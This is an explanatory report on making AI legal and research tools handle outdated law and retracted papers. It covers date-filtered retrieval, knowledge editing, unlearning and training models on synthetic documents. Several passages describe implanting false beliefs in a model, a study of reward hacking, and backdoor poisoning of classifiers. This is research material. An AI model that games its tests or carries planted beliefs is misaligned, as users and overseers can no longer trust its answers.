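| Older version | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Older version | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

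Some of the scores from memory are too high, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right from memory on recent amendments, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. With the date filter, nearly half of its answers had fully correct reasoning.

Other scores may be too low, because models were instructed to refuse if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to answer 25 of the 113 single-provision questions about older law from memory. If all 25 refusals were counted as wrong, excluding them would raise its score from 35% to about 45%, still far below its score with the filter.

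Web search was unreliable, as in the CaseFacts test. On the questions about older versions, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a 0-to-1 scale when the facts dated from late 2014 or later. The other settings showed no such significant difference. Prior and colleagues think search engines favor recent pages and so return the current statute even when the question is about an old one.

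The filtered systems also had a curated database with the full text of each provision, so the gap between them and web search doesn't measure the effect of the filter alone. To isolate that effect, Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of the questions. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figure.

They conclude that legal search systems should treat validity on the relevant date as a "hard constraint". A version *v* may enter the search for date *t* only if

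start(*v*) ≤ *t* < end(*v*),

and the system ranks only the versions that pass. The alternative is a soft preference, which lowers the score of a version with the wrong dates but leaves it in the running. Suppose the current blood-test provision scores 0.92 for similarity to the question and the 2017 version scores 0.90. A penalty of 0.01 would still put the wrong version first. Successive versions of a provision share most of their words, so such small differences are likely, and a soft preference could easily fail.

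However, a hard constraint works only if the system uses the right date. Every question in this test contained a date that determined the right version of the law. A real dispute may involve several dates, and if the system picks the wrong one, the filter removes the correct law before it reaches the model.

Precedents are even harder to filter, and Prior and colleagues leave them for future research. In Jesse Montejo's case, a filter based on the date of the events would have selected *Jackson*, even though its overruling applied to him because his appeal was still open. A filter for precedents would need to use the stage of the case as well as the date of the events.

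### Looking up a past rule in a dated store

The German system stored the dates of each version. de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, proposes also storing the official act that started each version and the act that ended it. One example is Article 6 of Brazil's Constitution, which lists social rights:

| Version | Act that started it | Right added | Act that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
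| 1 | Constitution of 1988 | (original list) | Amendment 26 (2000) |
| 2 | Amendment 26 (2000) | Housing | Amendment 64 (2010) |
| 3 | Amendment 64 (2010) | Food | Amendment 90 (2015) |
| 4 | Amendment 90 (2015) | Transportation | Amendment 114 (2021) |
| 5 | Amendment 114 (2021) | Basic income | None recorded |

Suppose a user asks what the opening clause of Article 6 said on May 20, 2001. The system would answer in four steps:

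1. The language model works out that the question concerns Article 6, and the software returns a ranked list of provisions the user might mean.
2. Once the model has chosen one, the software looks up the version in force on May 20, 2001. This is version 2.
3. The software fetches the text of that version, which lists housing among the social rights but not food.
4. The model writes the answer, and a log records the provision, the version and the amendment behind it.

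A language model carries out the first and last steps, so they can contain the usual language model errors. The middle two are database lookups that always give the same result for the same data. If the user asked about 1999 instead, the software would return version 1, which does not mention housing. A system that stored only the current text would wrongly suggest that the right to housing already existed then.

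The store also separates the date a rule had legal effect from the date the system recorded it. If an official correction later changes the record, a lawyer may need to know both what the law was on a past date and what the records showed at the time.

de Martim offers this as a design and has not tested its accuracy. If nobody enters an amendment, the lookup will work perfectly and return the wrong version. The design therefore moves much of the work from the search to the people who maintain the store, who face the same problem as citator editors.

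Court rulings are harder to record than amendments because they can change what a rule means without changing its wording. The presumption of innocence in Article 5 of Brazil's Constitution has had the same text since 1988. In 1991 the country's supreme court held that it allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal. The court began requiring a final judgment in 2009, returned to its 1991 position in 2016, and restored the 2009 position in 2019. A store that tracked only the text would show one version for the whole period. De Martim would record each ruling as an event that changes the rule's current meaning, so a search for 2017 would return the same text as one for 2010 but a different interpretation.

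This works if a court announces the change. When a later decision only seems to conflict with an earlier one, de Martim's rule against silently inferring an overruling applies. I find this rule convincing for what the store should record as settled, because a system that inferred overrulings could have marked *Lemon* as overruled decades too early.

But waiting for an official ruling would also recreate the citators' delays in flagging overridden decisions. Sending a possible change to a lawyer, de Martim's other option, suits those cases better. The store could mark the old rule "possibly displaced, unconfirmed" and show both texts. This would help only if such marks were rare enough that lawyers kept reading them.

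### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

Bad sources should be easier for an AI system to identify in science than in law. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally withdraws the whole paper, so the system doesn't have to work out which parts survived, as it would with a partly overruled case. The journal also normally publishes a notice, and Retraction Watch, a news site, keeps a database of retractions.

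Even so, chatbots have often missed retractions. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. ChatGPT evaluated the quality of each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall says that ChatGPT also repeated some retracted findings as true.

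That test could not show whether the model was unable to identify the retractions or just didn't mention them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked directly whether each had been retracted. The models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted. When given the full text of papers that had not been retracted, they wrongly reported a retraction in just 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

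All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses would have produced about 0.5 such matches. So training had left some trace of these retractions. But the models' explanations were usually wrong and sometimes included a detailed but invented retraction notice.

Tools with access to a research database did not necessarily do better. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best and answered all five questions correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview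 or relevant articles, the nine tools included between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning.

A tool can use few retracted sources without being careful. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions about retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT 4o based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek may have avoided retracted papers mostly by failing to find them.

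The clearest evidence that filtering helps comes from Consensus, an AI search engine for research. In a June 2025 test of research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, Consensus used 18 of them without mentioning the retractions, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by beSpacific. The company then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In August, Consensus cited only five of the papers, according to a longer excerpt in the AI Incident Database. The company may have made other changes too, but the size of the drop suggests that missing retraction data had caused much of the problem. The remaining five show that combining several lists still left gaps.

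### Ranking sources by credibility

If no official record marks a document as bad, a system can try to estimate how credible it is. *CrEst* (2025) scores each retrieved document by its similarity to the others, on the assumption that a credible document usually resembles the rest, and uses the scores when the model generates its answer. It applies the scores inside the model if the software has access to the model's internal workings, and can otherwise work through the model's input and output.

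Scoring sources by how well they agree with each other could help remove a stray piece of misinformation, but it assumes that the majority is right, and that assumption fails when a precedent has just been overruled. On the day the Supreme Court decided *Montejo*, one opinion rejected *Jackson* and 23 years of opinions applied it. An agreement score could rank the only correct statement of current law lowest. The same problem could affect the often-repeated "frightening and high" reoffending rate.

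Models also respond to a source's date and publisher, not only its content. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and others in which language models ranked passages higher when they were given newer, made-up publication dates, even though the text was the same. For a model answering legal questions, this bias would help with a question about *Casey* today but hurt with one about a blood test in early 2017. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news outlets. It compared those expectations for eight outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which are disputed.

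### Whether models heed a warning label

Fang's experiment with dates shows that a short label can change how a model ranks a source. There is also some evidence that models detect explicit warnings. Three retracted papers were accidentally included in Thelwall's comparison set, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. When given the full text, the three models correctly reported the retraction in eight of nine answers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found a similar pattern in the research tool Undermind, which often detected a retraction if the title in its database included the word "retracted" and missed it otherwise.

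Nine answers about three papers are a very small sample, and Thelwall asked specifically about retraction. A model may read a label correctly when asked about it and still use the paper's findings to answer an ordinary question. Ask Practical Law AI relied on an article whose title mentioned the overturning of *Roe* and still presented the standard from *Casey* as current law. A wrong label can also cause errors if the model follows it, as the incomplete record did in Shah and colleagues' test.

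A better experiment would give a model the same document with and without a warning, ask an ordinary question, and measure how often the answer changed. It should also include warnings about points irrelevant to the question, so that a model couldn't score well by rejecting every flagged document.

Even a correct document with a correct label may conflict with what the model learned in training. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on far more text supporting a general rule than a special exception, and may follow its training over the retrieved document. The German results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The date filter let through only the versions in force at the time, yet ChatGPT-5.2 fully met the standard for applying the right version in 48% to 56% of its answers about a single older provision. It may have used the current law it learned in training,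 but the search may also have missed the relevant provision, and the model refused to answer some questions.

Separating these explanations requires a test in which the correct document is always present. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) comes close, with 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs from web pages that support conflicting answers. But the study first showed the paragraphs to the model and kept only those that led it to the answer they supported. This filter suited a study of conflicts between documents, but it also removed any paragraph that the model had rejected because of what it learned in training.

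## Experiments in editing a false belief out of a model

A model may rely on what it learned in training even when a retrieved document carries a warning, so researchers have also tried knowledge editing, which changes the model itself. These edits usually work on the sentence they target but much less well on related facts, and older methods break down after a few hundred edits. Further training on thousands of documents that state the new claim changes the model more deeply, though not for every claim.

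### How ROME finds and rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME to test an idea about where language models store facts. These models are stacks of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word separately.

To locate a fact in GPT-2 XL, the researchers ran the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle" and they recorded its internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one state from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on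 average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers contributed most to this recovery.

ROME treats one of these feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, a value *v* represents what the model recalls about it, and a table of weights *W* turns one into the other, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

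1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after a number of short random texts, and average the results to get the key *k\**.
2. Search for a value *v\** that would make the model answer "Paris" while barely changing its description of what the Space Needle is. The weights stay fixed during the search.
3. Replace *W* with a new table *Ŵ* that returns *v\** for *k\** and disturbs the other stored values as little as possible.

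The third step has an exact solution. If *K* and *V* contain the existing keys and values, the task is to minimize ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖ subject to *Ŵk\** = *v\**, and the answer is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v\** − *Wk\**)(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k\**).

Here *C* = *KKᵀ* records how heavily existing keys use each direction, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by *k\** gives *v\**, so the edit always stores the new fact. *C* limits how much the edit changes other facts. Suppose keys have only two numbers, *C* has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the new key is (1, 1). The edit then shifts the value for a subject with the key (1, 0) by a tenth of the correction *v\** − *Wk\**. Without *C*, it would shift that value by half the correction.

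The researchers tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer on the original sentence (success) and on paraphrases (generality). To measure side effects, they asked it about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
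|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary further training | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The last column matters for law. After two of the other methods edited Curie's field, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine. A similar side effect could make a model report that neighboring precedents had lost their authority too.

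ROME edits also work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool for single facts, not for large-scale use.

### MEMIT and editing in bulk

Later that year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. It minimizes the total squared error over the old and new facts together. If *K₁* and *M₁* hold the new keys and values, the change to the weights is

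Δ = *RK₁ᵀ*(*C₀* + *K₁K₁ᵀ*)⁻¹, where *R* = *M₁* − *W₀K₁*.

*R* is the error that the old weights *W₀* make on the new facts, and *C₀* plays the same role as *C* in ROME, with a multiplier that sets how strongly to protect old facts. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, starting with the lowest and recalculating after each. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires an exact match on the new fact, while MEMIT allows an approximate one.

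In a test with 10,000 real facts, MEMIT got the model GPT-J to answer 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers used ROME to make the same edits one at a time, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and only 0.9% on unrelated ones.

### What should change when a precedent falls

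Suppose a developer has a model that still treats *Michigan v. Jackson* as good law, and edits it to hold that the Supreme Court overruled *Jackson* in *Montejo*. A good edit would have to pass all of these tests:

| | Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change | Is *Jackson* good law? | Yes | No |
| | Which precedent did *Montejo* overrule? | None | *Jackson* |
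| | In what year did *Jackson* lose its authority? | It hasn't | 2009 |
| | A defendant asks a judge for a lawyer, and the police then start an interrogation. Does *Jackson* make a waiver invalid? | Yes | No, though other rules may apply |
| | Does the rule to which *Harvey* made an exception still exist? | Yes | No |
| Should not change | What did *Jackson* hold? | The rule on waivers | The same |
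| | Has the Supreme Court overruled *Harvey*? | No | No |
| | Is *Edwards v. Arizona* still good law? | Yes | Yes |
| Historical, must stay the same | Was *Jackson* binding on trial courts in 1995? | Yes | Yes |
| | Could a trial judge in 2002 refuse to follow *Jackson* because it seemed wrong? | No | No |

The historical questions are the hardest to express as an edit. ROME and MEMIT represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (*Jackson*, status, overruled), with no date. MEMIT also doesn't allow a batch to give one subject two different objects for the same relation. A developer could define "status in 1995" as a separate relation, but would then have to decide which dates to protect. Even that would not settle every case, because the overruling applied to Jesse Montejo although the police had questioned him in 2002.

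Giving a model the wrong version of a law can make its answers worse. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 13 models questions from Thai court cases, with either the current text of the relevant statute or the text in force at the time. For 428 questions, a later amendment had changed the rule that decided the case. On these, the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points, on a scale where answers that agreed with the court averaged about 5. For another 331 questions, the amendment had changed only the wording, and the current text did not lower the score. The statutes were in the prompt, so the experiment did not test editing, but an edit that overwrote the old rule would leave a model with only the current version to apply to old cases.

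### Ripple-effect tests

Most of the first two groups in the *Jackson* table correspond to tests by Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, checks six things after an edit:

- whether logical consequences follow (if Prince has a new sibling, that person's sibling is Prince)
- whether the model can combine the edit with facts about the new object (the sibling's profession)
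- whether it can reach the edit from another subject (the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince)
- whether the edit also applies to the subject's other names
- whether other correct answers to the same question survive (Prince's existing siblings)
- whether unrelated facts about the subject stay the same (his mother)

The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method, MEND, on four models with 1.5 billion to 20 billion weights. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. They counted only edits that had worked on the target sentence, and only questions about facts the model had known before the edit. This ruled out failed edits and missing knowledge as causes, so the failures came from the edit's consequences.

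GPT-J did worse with popular subjects on one measure, whether it drew the right logical consequences from an edit. After ROME edits, it did so 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update. If so, a famous precedent that hundreds of later decisions depend on would be particularly hard to edit.

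Failed edits often produced new errors. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the model LLaMA, only about a fifth repeated the old answer. The model declined to answer in 45% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. A lawyer who knew the old rule might recognize an outdated answer but would have more trouble spotting an error that had not appeared in any source.

The best method in this test was to put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. With LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

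These models are now old, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found a significant gap between how well methods changed a fact and how well they changed the facts correlated with it.

### Keeping corrections in a separate memory

Other methods store corrections outside the original weights. SERAC, an early example that Meng and colleagues describe, sends questions about corrected facts through a separate set of weights. Others, such as GRACE and WISE, add memory modules to the model. In principle, a developer can inspect or remove a correction stored this way, much as a publisher can remove a flag from a case.

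The system still has to recognize when a correction applies. It should use an entry for *Jackson* to answer a question about waivers after an arraignment, even if the user never names the case, but not to answer every question about police interrogation. *HoReN* (2026) points out that this gets harder as the memory fills up, because the system has to tell apart more similar entries. A legal memory would fill up with similar entries quickly, since many precedents concern the same few constitutional rights.

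### Correcting real mistakes

Most of the early tests replaced true facts with false ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct mistakes that models had made. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, selected those that each model got wrong, and gave the right answer as the edit. Six methods fixed an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's errors, while the same kinds of methods scored about 96% under the usual tests.

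This average combines very different results. The four methods that change existing weights fixed 33% to 61% of the errors, with an average of 52%. WISE fixed 22% and GRACE 1%.

To explain the gap, Yang and colleagues replaced the usual test conditions with realistic ones. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8b on 3,000 questions. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Test condition | Further training | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
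|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 99% | 97% | 91% | 100% |
| Instructions added before the question | 94% | 93% | 91% | 84% | 41% |
| Model builds on its own words | 80% | 85% | 79% | 59% | 4% |
| A second model judges the whole answer | 75% | 78% | 70% | 48% | 0% |
| Model decides when to stop | 53% | 56% | 53% | 11% | 0% |

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct words so far as it produces its answer, so that an early mistake can't affect the rest. The test also cuts the output to the length of the right answer. Without that cut, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the right date and continued, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

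GRACE failed mainly for a different reason. Its score fell by more than half when the question came with ordinary instructions, which suggests that the method often failed to match the question to the edit stored in its memory. That is a serious weakness for a legal tool, because users rarely phrase a question exactly as a developer did.

Other tests support the general result. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) tested editing on more than 6,000 real errors and found that most methods performed poorly on five measures, including generality and side effects. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that all the standard tests, including free generation, examine only the text a model produces, so they can't show whether the edit replaced the old claim internally.

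### Making thousands of edits in a row

Courts keep overruling precedents, so a developer following their example would need to keep editing the model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, by changing facts one at a time. Both methods gradually disturbed other facts and lost earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many edits as MEMIT.

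Yang and colleagues found that, under realistic testing, further training kept an average of 40.5% of the corrections after 1,000 edits in sequence. The other five methods kept about 3% on average. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but almost none of its corrections worked.

Newer methods withstand much longer sequences of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the methods that survive long sequences all scale each new change using running statistics from earlier ones. Removing this scaling step made performance collapse immediately. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested another way of keeping weights stable with more than 20,000 separate edits.

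According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade after a few hundred edits, while those that account for them keep working for thousands. The paper's own method still performed well on the model Qwen3-8B after tens of thousands of edits. These results come from the field's standard measures, so they aren't directly comparable with the low scores that Yang and colleagues obtained under realistic conditions.

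For comparison, the Supreme Court has overruled a few hundred of its own decisions, and Bad Law Bot's list has tens of thousands of negative cases. An older editing method might therefore fail before it had covered all of the Court's overrulings, while the newest could perhaps handle a national database. But a method can preserve 40,000 edited sentences without updating the answers that depend on them.

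### An experiment with altered statutes

No published experiment appears to have edited a model to hold that a court has overruled a named precedent. The closest test concerns Chinese statutes. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *LeKUBE*, hired annotators from law schools to alter 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, for example by changing a penalty. They then tried to update four models with 6 billion to 13 billion weights and tested what each had learned. These are the results for Baichuan2-13B:

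| Update method | Recite the new article | Identify an article from its text | Spot what changed | Apply it to a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 51% | 55% | 42% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 32% | 99% | 67% | 64% |
| Keyword search for articles | 7% | 87% | 58% | 45% |
| Further training | 77% | 41% | 58% | 44% |
| Self-Edit | 100% | 1% | 56% | 47% |
| ROME | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

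Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about the new text, then trains it on them. Afterwards, Baichuan2 could recite every altered article perfectly, but it applied them to cases only slightly better than before. It had also largely stopped following instructions, which explains most of the 1% score. ROME did more damage, leaving three of the four models unable to answer any case questions. ROME was probably a poor fit because it usually inserts a name or a short phrase, and these articles averaged 124 Chinese characters.

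Putting the correct article in the prompt raised accuracy on the case questions by 22 points, but retrieving articles by keyword search raised it by only three. The search covered both old and new versions of the articles, each with a label. The main difficulty was probably finding the right article for a question that describes a dispute without naming a statute.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the updates affected answers about 60 articles that had not changed. Retrieval damaged these answers least, and ROME and Self-Edit damaged them most. The models are small and several years old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could achieve. The gap between reciting a new rule and using it is the more useful finding, because a developer who tested only recitation would have concluded that Self-Edit worked perfectly.

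### Training on documents that state the new claim

A model learns most of its facts from many different texts, so another approach is to train it on newly written texts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two others in *Believe It or Not*. For each false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced about 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

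The alternatives were a persuasive prompt, chosen as the best of 20, and AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME and MEMIT. The researchers used 24 false claims and measured how deeply the model held each one in three ways:

- *Generality*: whether the claim affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: whether the claim survived a warning that the model had just learned something false, or a four-turn debate with another model.
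- *Internal representation*: whether a simple classifier, trained on the model's internal states, could tell the claim from true statements.

Prompts affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on almost everything. Training on documents did well on both generality and robustness, except for the least plausible claims:

| Kind of claim | Example | After training on documents |
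|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | The strictest classifier could not tell these claims from true ones |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | The classifier missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenges, but the classifier detected it |
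| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in physics problems, but the model could identify it as false when asked to find errors |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which links short subjects to short objects. The researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into single sentences for it, although giving it more versions of each sentence didn't help. The first group of claims also looks easier than it was, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events whose false versions seemed plausible to the model before any training.

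It took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instill most claims. More varied documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related contexts. Giving the model more time to reason didn't help it reject a false claim, even when it was told to look for contradictions.

As a side effect, the model sometimes brought up the new claim when answering unrelated questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each invented document with a special marker that the model did not learn to produce. A legal model trained only on articles about *Montejo* might otherwise mention it when answering a question about contracts.

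Later work has found limits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to adopt whatever facts a developer lists in its prompt, which would make corrections much easier to change. The model held these facts more firmly than an ordinary model with a prompt, but it often gave them up under repeated challenge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents to change what a model believed about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score), but this did not protect the model from developing wider misbehavior when later training rewarded such hacks.

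It is also hard to verify that a model has come to believe a claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model trained this way may be playing a role or may express the claim only in some contexts, and researchers have no better way to check for an implanted belief than for an ordinary one.

Like most earlier editing tests, these experiments mostly inserted falsehoods, so their success rates may not carry over to corrections. Robustness also makes a mistaken edit harder to correct. If a developer misreads an overruling and trains a model on 40,000 documents about it, a user who points out the mistake will probably not be able to change the model's answer.

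### Whether plain statements work better in both fields

Courts reduced their citations to a precedent more sharply when the Supreme Court or Congress rejected it openly and completely. Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect when they revised a set of poor documents. The model's belief in the false claim became substantially stronger when the documents stated the claim more directly and contradicted it less, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect. Both findings suggest that a change is more likely to last if it is stated outright.

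The resemblance is only suggestive, because the causes are probably different. Judges may keep citing an overridden precedent because they never heard about the new statute, whereas a model in training processes every document it gets. The experiments also didn't compare complete rejections of a claim with partial ones, so they have no parallel to the finding about depth.

Authority also plays a different role. Lower courts stop following a Supreme Court precedent because of who overruled it, and a blog post with the same reasoning wouldn't have that effect. Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with well-known and credible ones, or removed them altogether, and the model adopted the claims about as readily as before. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will give more weight to one Supreme Court opinion than to hundreds of articles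 that repeat the old rule.

Researchers could test the comparison directly by inventing a court system that no model has encountered. They would train identical models on the same number of documents, but vary how the highest court treats a precedent. In one set it overrules the precedent by name, in another it limits the precedent to certain facts, and in a third it just decides a later case inconsistently with it. The questions in the *Jackson* table would show which models had dropped the old rule and whether they could still apply it to a case from before the change.

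## Experiments in unlearning bad sources

Unlearning removes the influence of some training data without putting anything in its place, whereas editing a model or training it on new documents gives it a new claim. Most unlearning methods need a nearly complete list of the bad data, which developers who train on web text rarely have.

### The ideal and the approximations

Suppose a developer trained a model on a collection of documents *D* and now wants to remove some of them, the forget set *F*. Ideally, the result would behave like a model trained from scratch on everything else:

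unlearn(model, *F*) ≈ train(*D* − *F*).

Because retraining takes so much computation, most methods adjust the trained model instead. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual text. Unlearning methods use the average loss on the forget set, *L_F*, and often the average loss on the documents to keep, *L_R*.

| Method | What it minimizes | Effect |
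|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −*L_F* | Makes the forget set ever less likely, with no natural stopping point |
| Gradient difference | −*L_F* + λ*L_R* | Does the same while practicing on the text to keep; λ sets the balance |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Average over *F* of (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p₀*)ᵝ) | Compares *p* with the original model's probability *p₀* and eases off as *p* falls |
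| Abstention training | The loss on replies such as "I don't know" | Teaches the model to decline |

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, warns that methods that change a model's weights can badly damage its general abilities. NPO reduces this danger by pushing less hard as *p* falls. When *p* equals *p₀*, it pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push is only about 2% as strong once *p* has fallen to a hundredth of *p₀*. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model answers, for example by altering the user's input.

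### From TOFU and MUSE to current tests

Early benchmarks supplied a complete forget set, the data a model must unlearn. TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether models can forget synthetic biographies. Since the people are invented, no other training text should describe them, and researchers know exactly what the model must forget. MUSE, from the same year, compared eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights, using criteria that matter to data owners and model developers.

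*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes one of the newer tests, Eval-DU, which checks whether a model can still deduce the forgotten fact from what it retains. The town with the e-scooters had this problem, because deleting a statement that riders need insurance changes nothing if the two rules that imply it remain.

By these standards, unlearning still doesn't work reliably. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that most methods hide knowledge rather than remove it and that none reliably matches retraining.

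Unlearning may also add little when a developer has the correct facts to teach. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tested this with misinformation in models that process text and images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned the true facts about as well after each of five unlearning methods (factuality scores of 9.19 to 9.23) as it did without unlearning (9.26). Only one method left the model with much less of the misinformation. After that method, the model scored 4.55 on the material it should have forgotten, compared with 7.87 to 8.49 after the other four and 8.36 without unlearning.

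### When only some of the bad data is known

Most unlearning research is about privacy. A person asks a company to delete specific records, so the company knows what to remove. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied a different problem, in which the data is wrong and the developer has found only part of it. They defined the share found as

α = number of bad items found / number of bad items in the training data.

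If α is below 1, retraining is no longer the ideal, because the new model is still trained on the remaining bad items. For example, if a developer deleted *Sutton* and retrained a model on everything else, the model would still be trained on *Sutton*'s disability test, because the circuit decisions that adopted the test also state it.

Goel and colleagues tested five methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to some training images and labeled them as one category, so the classifier learned to assign that category to any image with the patch. In the confusion test, they swapped labels between two similar categories, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the bad images.

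| Method | Poisoned images | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the images found | No improvement below 80% found; best at 100% | Improved steadily as the share rose |
| Further training on the remaining images | Poor | Better than SCRUB |
| SCRUB: move away from the old answers on the bad images and stay close on the rest | Somewhat better than further training, still poor | Worse than further training |
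| Bad Teacher: make answers on the bad images random | Poor | Poor |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD): shrink the weights that matter most to the bad images | Worked with only 10% found | No improvement |

In the poisoning experiment, 500 training images, or 1% of the data, were poisoned. Retraining without the 80% that had been found did not remove the fault from the classifier, even though only 100 poisoned images remained among 49,500 good ones.

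SSD worked on the poison because the fault depended on a few weights. The method calculates the ratio of each weight's importance for the bad images to its importance for the rest. This ratio reached about 800 for a few weights in the poisoned model, so SSD could shrink those weights. With the swapped labels, it stayed below 200 and no small group of weights stood out. SSD also reduced accuracy on unaffected images, by an average of 8.9 points in one of the poisoning tests. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% with a modified version of SSD.

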